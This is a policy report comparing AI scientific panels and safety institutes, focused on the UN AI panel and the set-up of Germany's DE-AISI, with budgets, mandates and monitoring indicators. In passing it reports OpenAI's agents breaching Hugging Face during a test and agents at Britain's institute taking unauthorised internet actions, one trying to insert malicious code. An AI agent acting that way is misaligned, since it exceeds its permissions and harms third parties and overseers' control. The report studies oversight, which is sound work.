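The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 experts to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel cannot look at military uses of AI.

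More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. Bengio therefore leads both AI panels, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated groups would be.

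The panel's members decide how to turn the research into a report. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally, and they publish their findings without UN review or approval. The panel presents an annual report to governments at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and can issue shorter briefs when it thinks they are needed.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) completed its preliminary report in three months, with one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. It found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It also concluded that testers should evaluate the whole system, including its tools and users, not just the model. The panel found little evidence on whether rules for AI work in practice.

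The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its latest publication, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The brief covers the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that the incident combined three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel warned that stopping these agents did not show that people could control more capable ones, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. It plans its next annual report for the Global Dialogue in May 2027.

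Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), three earlier critics of the panel, argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem and neglected companies' legal liability. This is partly unfair, since the press release named neglected basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But the disagreement shows that a panel makes a judgement when it frames a question, even if it recommends nothing.

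### The bodies side by side

| Body | Who appoints the experts | Legal basis | Right to information | Own experiments or review | Speed | Who controls publication | Must anyone respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Its scientific leaders, mostly from government nominees | Decision by two UN bodies | None | Review only | Six to seven years a cycle | Governments approve the summary line by line | No |
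| Office of Technology Assessment (closed 1995) | Its staff, under a board of members of Congress | 1972 Act | Subpoena, through the board | Review and commissioned analysis; no laboratories | Often more than a year | The board | No |
| Climate Change Committee | UK and devolved governments | 2008 Act | No power to compel companies | Review and its own modelling | Yearly progress reports | The committee | Yes, the government |
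| SAGE | Government chief scientific adviser | None | None of its own; departments supply data | Review and rapid modelling | Days, sometimes hours | The government | No |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair picks writers; governments nominate advisers | Agreement at a summit | None | Review only | About a year, with shorter updates | The chair | No |
| UN panel on AI | UN General Assembly | UN resolution | None | Review only | Yearly reports; briefs within months | The panel | No |
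| AI safety institute | The institute or its ministry, as employer | Usually a government decision | Usually voluntary agreements with companies | Its own tests and research | Days to months | The institute or its ministry, within its agreements with companies | Usually no |

### New evidence and published evidence

The main difference is that an AI safety institute can gather its own evidence, while the two AI panels can only assess what others have made available to them. An institute can test an unreleased model and discover something that nobody outside the company knew, or that the company had missed.

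The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. An institute with access to the agents could have run them again under similar conditions to see whether they repeated the behaviour and whether a new safeguard stopped it.

Unlike an institute's testers working alone, a panel can compare many studies, notice that a result depends on one laboratory's method, and consider effects on jobs or children that no test of a model would measure. A panel is therefore better at judging the state of a whole field, while an institute is better placed to find out quickly whether a particular model is dangerous.

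The panels also need good evidence from institutes. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the UN panel had criticised developers' safety assessments while relying heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. The panel could explain how it allows for this, but it cannot supply the missing evidence by running its own tests. An institute can supply some of it if it publishes its results. If it keeps them all secret, ministers may be better informed, but the panels and the public will still depend on the companies.

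### What each gains and loses

**Speed.** The UN panel's preliminary report cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, a yearly report's figure would be three to eight times too low by the time the next edition came out. After a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, it would be more than a thousand times too low. A slow review cannot keep track of what models can do, but it can still be useful for questions that change less quickly, such as who should be liable for harm.

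Faster work gets less checking. Oweke noted that the UN panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The panel released the September brief as an "advance unedited version". An institute's results may get even less outside review, because reviewers often cannot see the model.

An institute may be less open than a scientific advisory panel. Readers can look up the studies a panel cites and judge whether it has described them fairly. An institute may have to withhold the developer's confidential information and the exact questions it used to test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons, so outsiders have to trust its staff. But the institute can study risks that a panel cannot examine from published papers.

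**Independence.** Unlike the IPCC's reports, the UN panel's do not need government approval, but the panel receives support from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues found that its preliminary report did not disclose the amount of this support or the members' individual interests. They did not consider this evidence of improper influence, but they wanted the panel to publish full declarations and set up a conflict-of-interest committee. Oweke counted four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

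Oweke also reported that governments had not wanted to leave the panel's secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the secretariat, although according to the panel's FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

An institute's independence is also limited because ministers can replace its leader or change the subjects it works on, and because a tester who expects to need access to a company's next model may hesitate to publish a harsh assessment of the current one. Panel members who work only from published research don't need that access, so they have less reason to hold back criticism.

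**Legitimacy.** The IPCC's slow approval process gives many governments a stake in its conclusions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) tried to keep some of this advantage in its proposal for the UN panel, which paired a council of 40 member states with a smaller committee of experts. The General Assembly created only a panel of experts. During the negotiations, according to Oweke, developing countries had wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel, while richer countries firmly opposed giving governments any influence over it.

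Despite its broad representation, the panel has not won the support of the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that the United States refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" and objected to how the panel's members were chosen.

A national institute needs only its own government's authority to begin work, but other countries may doubt its results, particularly when it tests a foreign rival's model. Joint tests with institutes abroad can help, as can sending published results to an international panel for review.

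### Which safeguards an institute could copy

Some of the advisory bodies' safeguards would take an institute more time, or reduce its access more, than others. Line-by-line approval by governments would be a poor choice, because a model could be on sale before they agreed on a summary of its risks. Giving the developer the same power over an institute's report would be even worse. The developer should be able to correct factual errors and ask the institute to remove trade secrets, but not to change the conclusions.

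**Fixed terms** would barely slow an institute or reduce its access. They are most useful for the director, who may have to publish results that embarrass a minister or a company. A fixed term protects a director only if the rules also limit the reasons for dismissal. However, a government may then find it harder to replace a director who is doing the job badly.

**Published dissent** would help because two competent testers can interpret the same result differently. Suppose a model completes most steps of a simulated cyberattack but fails at the last one. One tester may conclude that a real attacker could easily finish the attack, while another thinks the last step is the hard part. Ministers should know about this disagreement before they act.

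The International AI Safety Report's rule is a better model for handling disagreement than the UN panel's practice. The UN panel wrote that its report represented a broad consensus and that no member had to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues objected that this played down disagreement, although the panel's task included documenting it. Readers would learn much more from a short note on who disagreed with which finding and why.

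A company could quote a tester's published dissent to dismiss a warning, and a detailed note of the dissent might reveal how to complete an attack. The institute could keep the full disagreement in a secure version for ministers and publish a shorter one. Writing the note should take hours rather than months, so it probably wouldn't slow the institute down much.

**A duty to respond** would make the most difference to an institute without legal powers, because ministers would have to give reasons if they did not act on its advice. The government already has this duty to the Climate Change Committee, with about three and a half months to answer the committee's progress report. That is too long for AI, where a company may plan to release a dangerous model within days.

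An institute would therefore need at least two deadlines for government replies. The government could reply publicly to an ordinary report within a few months. For an urgent finding, ministers could have to reply to the institute within days and inform a parliamentary committee cleared to see secret material. They could publish their reasons once doing so would no longer help an attacker. The rules should also define which findings require a reply, since a duty to answer every minor test would waste officials' time.

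The duty might reduce the institute's access, because a company may refuse a voluntary test if it expects a bad result to lead to a public statement by a minister. The Climate Change Committee's experience does not show whether this would happen, because the committee can do most of its work without polluters' permission.

One answer is to apply the duty to refusals as well. If a company denied access, the institute would report the refusal and the government would have to say what it planned to do. Refusing a test would then also draw public attention. This would work best against companies that want government contracts or fear regulation, and less well against a foreign developer with little business in the country.

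Another danger is that ministers would try to influence a finding before they had to answer it. The Climate Change Act reduces this risk by barring ministers from directing the content of the committee's advice and by letting the committee publish it. An institute inside a ministry may have neither protection. Requiring ministers to respond to its findings could even make matters worse if the institute had no right to publish them, because ministers could avoid an awkward reply by keeping a finding secret.

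## Setting the mandate, the place in government, the budget and the staff

A government that founds an AI safety institute has to decide which risks the institute will study, which part of the state will run it, and how much it can spend on staff and computing power. Germany is making these decisions now. It chose the British institute as its model in June 2026, but by late October it had no concrete plan for the long-term organisation, staff or budget of its own institute, DE-AISI.

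### What Germany has settled so far

The National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to create DE-AISI. Cyberattacks were the immediate concern. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes a public debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, against the German financial system. The government also wanted the institute to examine laws for use in a crisis, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). CADE's *Germany plans AI safety institute to assess risks of advanced models* reported that ministers had not yet announced a structure, a mandate or a timetable.

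Germany's digital and interior ministries set up the institute jointly, according to why.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). They began with a "nucleus" of existing staff from two agencies: the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which handles cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks. The BSI is responsible for the security of AI models and the Bundesnetzagentur for their safety. Pralle and colleagues report that the nucleus was at work by early August and was already talking to the British and French institutes. The institute officially launched in Berlin on 31 August, without a photo call or ceremony, dpa-AFX reports in *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

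This approach got DE-AISI started within three months, without waiting for a new law, but it put off the harder decisions. Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reports that in October the government told parliament it would expand the institute step by step and had no concrete long-term plans.

| Decision | Settled by late October 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
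| Function | Scientific and technical advice, without regulatory powers | Who must act on a serious finding |
| Scope | Security and safety of advanced models | What the second phase will add |
| Location | Berlin for the first phase | Location for the second phase |
| Legal form | A "virtual" institute that draws on two agencies | A state-owned company, a public agency or something else |
| Resources | Existing capacity at the two agencies | Permanent budget, staff numbers and pay rules |

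The decision to keep regulation out of the institute's mandate had broad support. Kira, a German centre that studies AI risks, was already campaigning in 2025 for an independent scientific institute that would not be a regulator (lobby-register entry *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The main disagreement is about what the institute should study.

### Security, safety and rights

"Security" usually means protection against people who want to do harm, while "safety" also covers harm that nobody intended. With AI the two overlap. For example, if an AI agent breaks into a company's computers while carrying out a harmless task, the company has suffered a security breach that nobody intended. Germany uses both words in the full name of DE-AISI, the AI Safety and Security Institute. Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name in 2025, but the institute still studies loss of control. Companies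 and the public can therefore learn more about an institute's work from a list of subjects in its founding decision than from its name.

Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) argues for a narrow mandate. Bitkom, an association of more than 2,300 digital companies, wants DE-AISI to study how frontier models affect Germany's national security and sovereignty. It names four risks: hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. The institute would test models, research safeguards and send ministries regular reports on the state of the technology. It would leave employment, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to others, along with industrial questions such as the expansion of data centres.

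Bitkom argues that other authorities already deal with the excluded subjects. It also expects a tight mandate to protect the institute from politicians who want to use it for their own ends, and to help it build a strong technical reputation, which would attract researchers and persuade companies to share unreleased models. Pralle and colleagues add that under a vague mandate, a developer may hold back if it suspects that the institute will go from being a scientific partner to being a regulator.

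Bitkom's members include nearly all the large global technology companies, which have an interest in a narrow institute because it would look at fewer of their products' effects on workers and customers. The argument about focus is still good. The claim that other authorities cover the excluded subjects needs checking in each country, because an authority may have the legal power to act against a biased recruitment system but no staff who can test one.

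Wählisch reports that researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want a wider mandate, with the institute also studying privacy, ethics, human oversight of AI, and how employers, hospitals, the police and other public services use it. People already meet AI in these areas, whereas some of the dangers on Bitkom's list have yet to cause serious harm. A public institute that ignored these areas might also struggle to explain to taxpayers what it does for them.

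Testing for security risks and testing for discrimination require different people and resources. An institute needs hackers and engineers to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Testing whether a recruitment system discriminates requires data on applicants, the employer's cooperation and someone who knows discrimination law. A small institute that attempts both may do neither well. The founders of Britain's institute included bias among its subjects in 2023, but ministers ruled out a focus on it fifteen months later.

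The German government may widen the mandate in another direction. Its August announcement says DE-AISI will eventually assess the opportunities of advanced AI as well as the risks, and pass security findings on to business and civil society. Sharing findings is easy to justify, since a bank can't defend itself against an attack it doesn't know about. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, also wants research tied closely to practice. Assessing opportunities is riskier, because an institute that has to promote a technology's benefits may come under pressure to soften its warnings. Bitkom's argument for a tight mandate applies here too.

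A reasonable compromise is to give the institute a narrow core mandate and a duty to help other authorities. The institute would choose its own work on weapons, hacking and loss of control. A data protection or equality authority could ask it for technical help on a particular case and pay for the staff time. Similarly, other government departments already ask the British institute for advice regularly. In a country where no other public body can test AI, the government should either give the institute a wider mandate and enough money to carry it out, or pay for testers elsewhere.

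The mandate also has to specify which models the institute will examine. Pralle and colleagues advise against copying the EU AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk, because it would leave out specialised systems such as genome language models, which work with DNA sequences and might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They also want the definition to cover open-weight models and future designs, but warn that too broad a definition could overstretch the institute. One way to handle this is to define the mandate by the harm a model could cause and let the director publish a yearly list of priorities.

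### Where to put the institute

| Place | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry or central government office | AISI in Britain | Close to ministers and to secret information | A new government can move or redirect it quickly |
| Standards agency | CAISI at NIST | Technical reputation and working relations with industry | Further from ministers, and dependent on the agency's budget |
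| University | Singapore's institute at Nanyang Technological University | Access to researchers and a culture of open publication | Hard to handle state secrets, and far from decisions |
| Body with its own statute | Britain's Climate Change Committee | A law can protect its mandate, its leaders and its right to publish | Slow to set up and harder to adapt |

Early experience suggests that a new body can hire faster than an old one. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Brussels think tank CFG, counted how many days after announcing its senior leadership each body made key hires. The American institute had hired Paul Christiano as head of AI safety within 74 days, and the British taskforce had several well-known researchers within 81. The EU's AI Office, which grew out of existing parts of the European Commission and also had a law to enforce, still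 had no head of its AI safety unit after 104. Singapore is a counterexample, since it expanded an existing centre and had already tested a frontier model for weaknesses. A body's age may therefore matter less than whether its director can recruit without going through the parent body's usual procedures.

The powers of Germany's existing agencies create a conflict between advice and enforcement. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) coordinates supervision under the EU's AI Act and itself supervises types of product that no federal authority previously regulated. The BSI has enforcement powers in information security. Pralle and colleagues write that a developer might fear voluntarily showing DE-AISI a weakness in an unreleased model, because the Bundesnetzagentur could use the information to ask the European Commission to act against the company. They suggest that DE-AISI give the two agencies only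 general findings that do not identify a developer.

That would make companies more willing to cooperate, but it could also leave a regulator unaware of a specific, serious danger. Wählisch wants Germany to set out in advance which authority can demand a correction and when other authorities must get involved. The two proposals are compatible if the rules name a few exceptions, such as an immediate threat to life or critical infrastructure, and companies know them before sharing anything.

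France formed its institute from four existing organisations with expertise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation, without creating a new legal entity. This approach is cheap and quick, and it suits a country that already has strong laboratories. But each organisation has its own priorities, and the institute's director may not be able to move people from one task to another.

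For the long term, both Bitkom and Pralle and colleagues favour turning DE-AISI into a GmbH, a limited liability company, with the federal government as its only owner. The precedent is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, a company with its own statute, passed in 2023. The statute lets SPRIND decide for itself whether there are compelling reasons to pay above public-sector rates. SPRIND can also carry over up to 30% of its annual federal funding to the next year, which would help an institute whose testing plans may change within weeks.

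A GmbH has these freedoms only if parliament grants them by law. Bitkom wants legislation for this reason, and also to give the institute access to classified information in the longer run. A company is not necessarily more independent of politicians either, because the government, as the only shareholder, would appoint the director and could issue instructions. A statute could limit those instructions to administrative matters and guarantee the institute's right to publish, much as British law protects the content of the Climate Change Committee's advice.

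The choice of city attracted more public attention than the legal form. Munich, Darmstadt, Dresden, Bonn and Saarbrücken all had supporters, and the state of Saarland offered to pay the institute's rent for a time. Saarbrücken is strong in research, with two Max Planck Institutes, a leading cybersecurity centre and the DFKI. Berlin is closer to the ministries that will need advice at short notice, sometimes about classified material, and recruits may be more willing to move there. Berlin's advantages matter more for an institute that mainly advises the federal government than for one that mainly does research, so Germany should decide the second phase's tasks before it reopens the competition.

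### How a change of government can affect an institute

The US Commerce Department created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after President Biden's executive order on AI. Congress had not passed a law establishing the institute, and voted each year on the budget of its parent agency, NIST. CFG warned before the 2024 election that this made the institute more dependent on short-term politics than its British counterpart. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in June his administration renamed the institute CAISI. According to Wählisch, the revised mission gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness.

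Britain's institute has continued through two changes of prime minister since 2023, the second of which led to a new parent department. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the abolition of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute from the start. Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’* reports that science and innovation policy went to an enlarged business department.

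AISI probably moved to the Cabinet Office, as Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* and MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) both report. Some sources instead place it in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which Burnham created at the same time. But the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists the two offices separately, and the Cabinet Office published the notice of a change in the institute's leadership in September.

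The two are easy to confuse because Louise Haigh, the minister for the Cabinet Office, is based in the new office. The office also contains an AI Taskforce, which is meant to use AI to support growth and improve public services. Ollie Ilott heads it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would become both the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser. For personal reasons, she was giving up her full-time posts as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI.

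AISI kept its name through the reorganisation and received more money three months later, while the American institute had to take on a new mission. Both governments made these changes without a law specific to the institute, and the outcomes differed mainly because the governments wanted different things. In June 2026, about a month before the British science and technology department was abolished, Bitkom cited AISI's success there when it recommended that Germany attach DE-AISI to its digital ministry. A government that puts its institute in a ministry should at least put in writing whether the institute keeps its budget, pay rules, security clearances and agreements with companies if the ministry is abolished.

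A statute would make sudden changes harder, though Congress's decision to stop funding the Office of Technology Assessment shows that a legal basis gives little protection without funding. Wählisch recommends stable funding, published research priorities and freedom to publish inconvenient findings. A government can grant all three by ordinary decision first and ask parliament to put them into law later.

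### Money, staff and computing power

The British institute has by far the largest published budget of its kind. Pralle and colleagues put it at £66 million a year, and Bitkom gives the equivalent as more than €76 million and reports over 250 staff. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (24 October 2026), HM Treasury promised an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards.

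The Treasury's announcement does not give a period for spending the £120 million. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year, an increase of about 60%. Over five years, it would add £24 million a year, or 36%. The £120 million is separate from the £100 million promised in the same announcement for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats.

| Body | Published funding | What it covers |
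|---|---|---|
| AISI, Britain | £66 million a year, plus £120 million over an unstated period | Over 250 staff, testing and research |
| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | $10 million for 2024/25 | The early institute, with around a dozen staff in October 2024 |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million at launch in 2024 | Setting up an office that also enforces the AI Act |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | About C$10 million a year |
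| Singapore's institute | S$50 million in 2022 | A set-up grant for the Digital Trust Centre, its predecessor |
| DE-AISI, Germany | No permanent budget | Proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year |

The figures for the American, European, Canadian and Singaporean bodies come from CFG's 2024 comparison, so they reflect initial rather than current spending. The gap was already large then. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate the American institute's $10 million was worth about £7.5 million.

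Bitkom wants Germany to set aside at least €100 million for DE-AISI's first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. It wants the government to release the money in stages, as the institute hires leading experts. This would protect taxpayers from funding an institute that cannot recruit the experts it needs. But good candidates will want to know that the money is secure before they leave jobs at AI companies. The government could meet both concerns by guaranteeing the full budget in law and releasing each instalment once the institute has filled an agreed number of technical posts.

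Pay is a harder problem than the total budget. German law generally forbids bodies that depend on federal money to pay their employees more than comparable federal staff. Meanwhile, pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment has risen 45% since 2023, according to a payroll company cited by Pralle and colleagues. Britain pays its institute's staff more than other civil servants. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reports that Bitkom wants salaries outside the standard public scales for DE-AISI too.

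No government institute is likely to match what the largest AI companies pay, and Bitkom does not expect one to. It thinks candidates will come mainly for the mission, the freedom to work quickly and the quality of their colleagues. It therefore wants Germany to hire a technical leader with an international reputation first and let that person choose the founding team. In Britain, the then prime minister personally helped to recruit the first experts. An institute that relies on a few well-known people suffers when they leave. A deputy who can take over and a written record of how the team runs its tests would reduce the damage.

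Germany wants to recruit the best people from anywhere in the world, and it wants an institute that can handle classified material. These aims may conflict, because foreign researchers may wait a long time for a security clearance or fail to get one. The institute could have people without a clearance study safeguards or test published models, while a smaller cleared team does the work involving weapons and intelligence.

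An institute needs its own computing power mainly for open-weight models, which it has to run itself. When it tests a company's closed model, the company usually runs it. Testers may also retrain an open-weight model to see whether its safeguards can be removed, and repeat a test hundreds of times because the answers vary. AISI has priority access to the British government's computers, which its budget may not fully reflect. Bitkom asks for secure, powerful equipment for DE-AISI and quick approval to use it.

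The budget has to cover people to supervise the tests, as well as chips and researchers. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at AISI took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and one tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. Wählisch notes that the institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring what it did.

### A worked budget for a mid-sized country

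No published budget fits a country much smaller than Britain or Germany that wants to do serious testing of its own. The British figures allow a rough estimate, which rests on these assumptions:

- The country has 18 million people, about as many as the Netherlands. Britain has about 69 million.
- The institute has 60 staff, roughly in proportion to AISI's 250.
- Each employee costs €304,000 a year. This is AISI's €76 million divided by 250, so it includes offices, equipment and research as well as pay.
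- A small institute costs 25% more per person, because secure rooms, managers and lawyers cost nearly as much for 60 people as for 250. The percentage is a guess.
- The country has no public supercomputer to lend. The institute rents 200 advanced AI chips all year at an assumed price of €3 per chip per hour.
- The institute keeps 10% in reserve for urgent tests.

| Item | Calculation | Annual cost |
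|---|---|---|
| Staff and running costs | 60 × €304,000 | €18.2 million |
| Extra cost of being small | 25% of €18.2 million | €4.6 million |
| Rented computing power | 200 × 8,760 hours × €3 | €5.3 million |
| Reserve | 10% of the items above | €2.8 million |
| **Total** | | **€30.9 million** |

This comes to about €1.70 per resident, compared with €1.10 in Britain before the extra £120 million, and €0.70 to €0.90 under the German proposals. The estimate probably includes some computing costs twice, since AISI's budget already covers a share of them. It could be too low, though, if the country has to pay more to attract staff. If pay makes up half of the cost per employee and has to rise by 45%, the total goes up by about €4.5 million.

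An institute half the size, with 30 staff and 100 chips, would have half as many testers but cost only 42% less, because the extra cost of being small would still be €4.6 million. The total would be €17.9 million. A government that can't afford this should consider adding a team to an existing cybersecurity agency or university, which already has secure rooms and lawyers.

### What to leave to partners

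The ten members of the international network of institutes can compare methods and share some of the work. Germany is not yet a member, but joint statements with Britain and France indicate that DE-AISI is meant to join.

The network's early joint tests were mainly about how reliable such testing is. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They measured its general knowledge, its abilities in several languages and its tendency to invent things when answering questions about a given text. Small differences in how the teams ran the tests changed the results.

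Singapore led a second exercise in February 2025. Testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and their strength also varied with the type of harm. The testers also found that an AI system could not always replace a human in judging whether an answer was harmful, and that some translations needed to account for local culture.

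The third exercise, later in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The participants were more interested in finding out how to test an agent consistently than in ranking the models, since an agent takes many steps and can fail at any of them.

These exercises give a small country a cheap way to train testers and check its methods against those of larger institutes. They do not replace tests of the newest closed models, because a result for an open-weight model may not apply to a more capable system that only its developer can run.

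Such a country can leave several expensive jobs to others. Britain and the United States already have agreements to test leading American models before release. Few countries could quickly assemble the specialists needed to test whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons. A small institute can also use AISI's free Inspect platform instead of writing its own testing software. EU members can rely on the AI Office to supervise general-purpose models on the European market.

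A country has to do other work itself. A foreign institute is unlikely to test a model thoroughly in a language that few of its staff speak, and it does not know which old computer systems the country's hospitals and power companies still use. The government also needs people who can read a partner's report critically and explain what it means for the country. An institute of about 30 people could do this work, test important open-weight models soon after their release, and specialise in one subject that its partners need, such as safeguards in neglected languages. Partners would then be more willing to share their own results.

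Partners will not share everything. Their agreements with companies may forbid it, and their governments may keep findings about hacking or weapons for their own use. Pralle and colleagues warn that until Germany builds its own capacity, it will depend heavily on what institutes abroad choose to share. They add that the AI Office does not fill this gap, because the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market rather than on the security of one member state. Before a small country decides how many testers to hire, it should therefore ask its partners to put in writing which results they will share, how soon, and whether a change of government would end the arrangement.

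## Monitoring how AI develops and what it does in society

A test of one model shows what that model could do when tested. To plan ahead, a government also needs to know how fast models are improving, who uses them and what harm they do. Monitoring means collecting this information regularly and in the same way each time, so that officials notice changes early. An institute can do much of this without access to unreleased models, so monitoring is a good first job for a small institute.

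### The 2021 proposal

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments measure AI systematically, two years before the first AI safety institute opened. Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge, and Clark was already at Anthropic. They argued that companies had put facial recognition, deepfake tools and recommendation systems into wide use before governments understood the consequences. Governments had regular figures on the economy, such as inflation, but learned about AI mainly by calling experts together from time to time, which they considered too slow.

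AI researchers already produced much of the data that governments needed, including test scores, published papers and the amount of computing power each system used. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to collect this data continuously and to check products already on the market for harm. In their example, facial recognition, a 2018 research project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems worked less well for some genders and skin types. NIST tested more than a hundred systems the following year and also found large differences. Because companies update such systems all the time, Whittlestone and Clark thought that continual testing should replace occasional audits.

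They wanted governments to set the questions and keep the core data and tools, even if universities or companies did some of the work. Officials who did the measuring themselves would also learn enough to advise colleagues. They worried most that nobody would use a measurement body's results, so they recommended starting with small pilot projects that answered a question a department had already asked.

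They predicted that without such a programme, companies would increasingly know things that governments did not, and lawmakers caught by surprise would write hurried laws. They also expected the private sector to pay for measurement that suited its own interests. Private research groups now produce many of the figures that governments use, and AISI relies on some of them for its own trend estimates.

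Part of Whittlestone and Clark's proposal is out of date, namely that governments should test what any customer could buy and should not seek privileged access to companies' information. OpenAI's agents prepared to break into Hugging Face during an internal test, which no customer could have seen. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, therefore calls for laws requiring developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and for protection for employees who speak out.

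### A programme of eight indicators

The programme below covers what goes into AI and what comes out of it. The suggested intervals are based on how fast each figure tends to change.

| Indicator | Data source | Who holds the data | How often | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip sales, data-centre capacity | Chip makers and cloud companies; research groups publish estimates | Quarterly | Shows how many chips exist, not what they do |
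| Capabilities | The same tasks, repeated on each new model | Institutes, developers, non-profit evaluators | At each major release | Scores depend on the tools and budget a model gets |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Computing logs, experiments, staff time | Developers | Quarterly | Easy measures, such as lines of code, may not reflect progress |
| Gap between open-weight and closed models | Identical tests on both | Any institute that runs the tests | At each leading open-weight release | A past gap may not predict the next one |
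| Safeguards | Expert hours needed to break them | Institutes and developers | At each release and after major changes | An average hides weak spots |
| Use | Surveys, usage records, lists of AI tools | Statistics offices and developers | Surveys twice a year, records monthly | People misremember, and a download is not use |
| Incidents and near misses | Reports, logs, news | Developers, victims, public databases | Continuously | A rise may only mean better reporting |
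| Social effects | Experiments, repeated surveys, health and education data | Researchers and public services | Yearly, sooner for a popular new product | AI may not be the cause of a change |

A new institute without agreements with AI companies can start by surveying AI use, testing open-weight models and setting up a channel for the public to report incidents. The share of AI research done by AI is the hardest figure to get, since only the developers have the data.

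### Computing power and warning time

Monitoring computing power can give a government some notice before AI capabilities grow, because a company has to buy chips and build a data centre before it can train a larger model.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of newly added AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the group works from financial reports and analysts' estimates because chip makers often do not publish exact sales. It converts each type of chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 processors.

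A yearly growth factor is easier to plan with as a doubling time. If capacity grows by a factor *g* each year, it grows by *g* to the power *t*/12 in *t* months. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

For *g* = 2.5, this is 12 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about 9.1 months. Replacing ln 2 with ln 10 gives the time until capacity is ten times as large.

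| Yearly growth factor | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 12.0 months | 39.9 months |
| 2.5 | 9.1 months | 30.2 months |
| 3.0 | 7.6 months | 25.2 months |
| 3.3 | 7.0 months | 23.1 months |
| 4.1 | 5.9 months | 19.6 months |

Suppose a government needs a new testing centre by the time companies add ten times as much computing power each quarter as they do now, and the centre takes 24 months to build. If the government estimates that these additions grow 2.5-fold a year, it will expect to have 30 months and think it can wait six before starting. If they actually grow threefold, it has 25 months and can wait only one. Waiting six months would make the centre five months late.

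If growth is instead only twofold, the government has 40 months and will finish the centre well before it needs it. This wastes some money, but a late centre could leave dangerous models untested. Officials should therefore plan around the fast end of the plausible range, not the middle.

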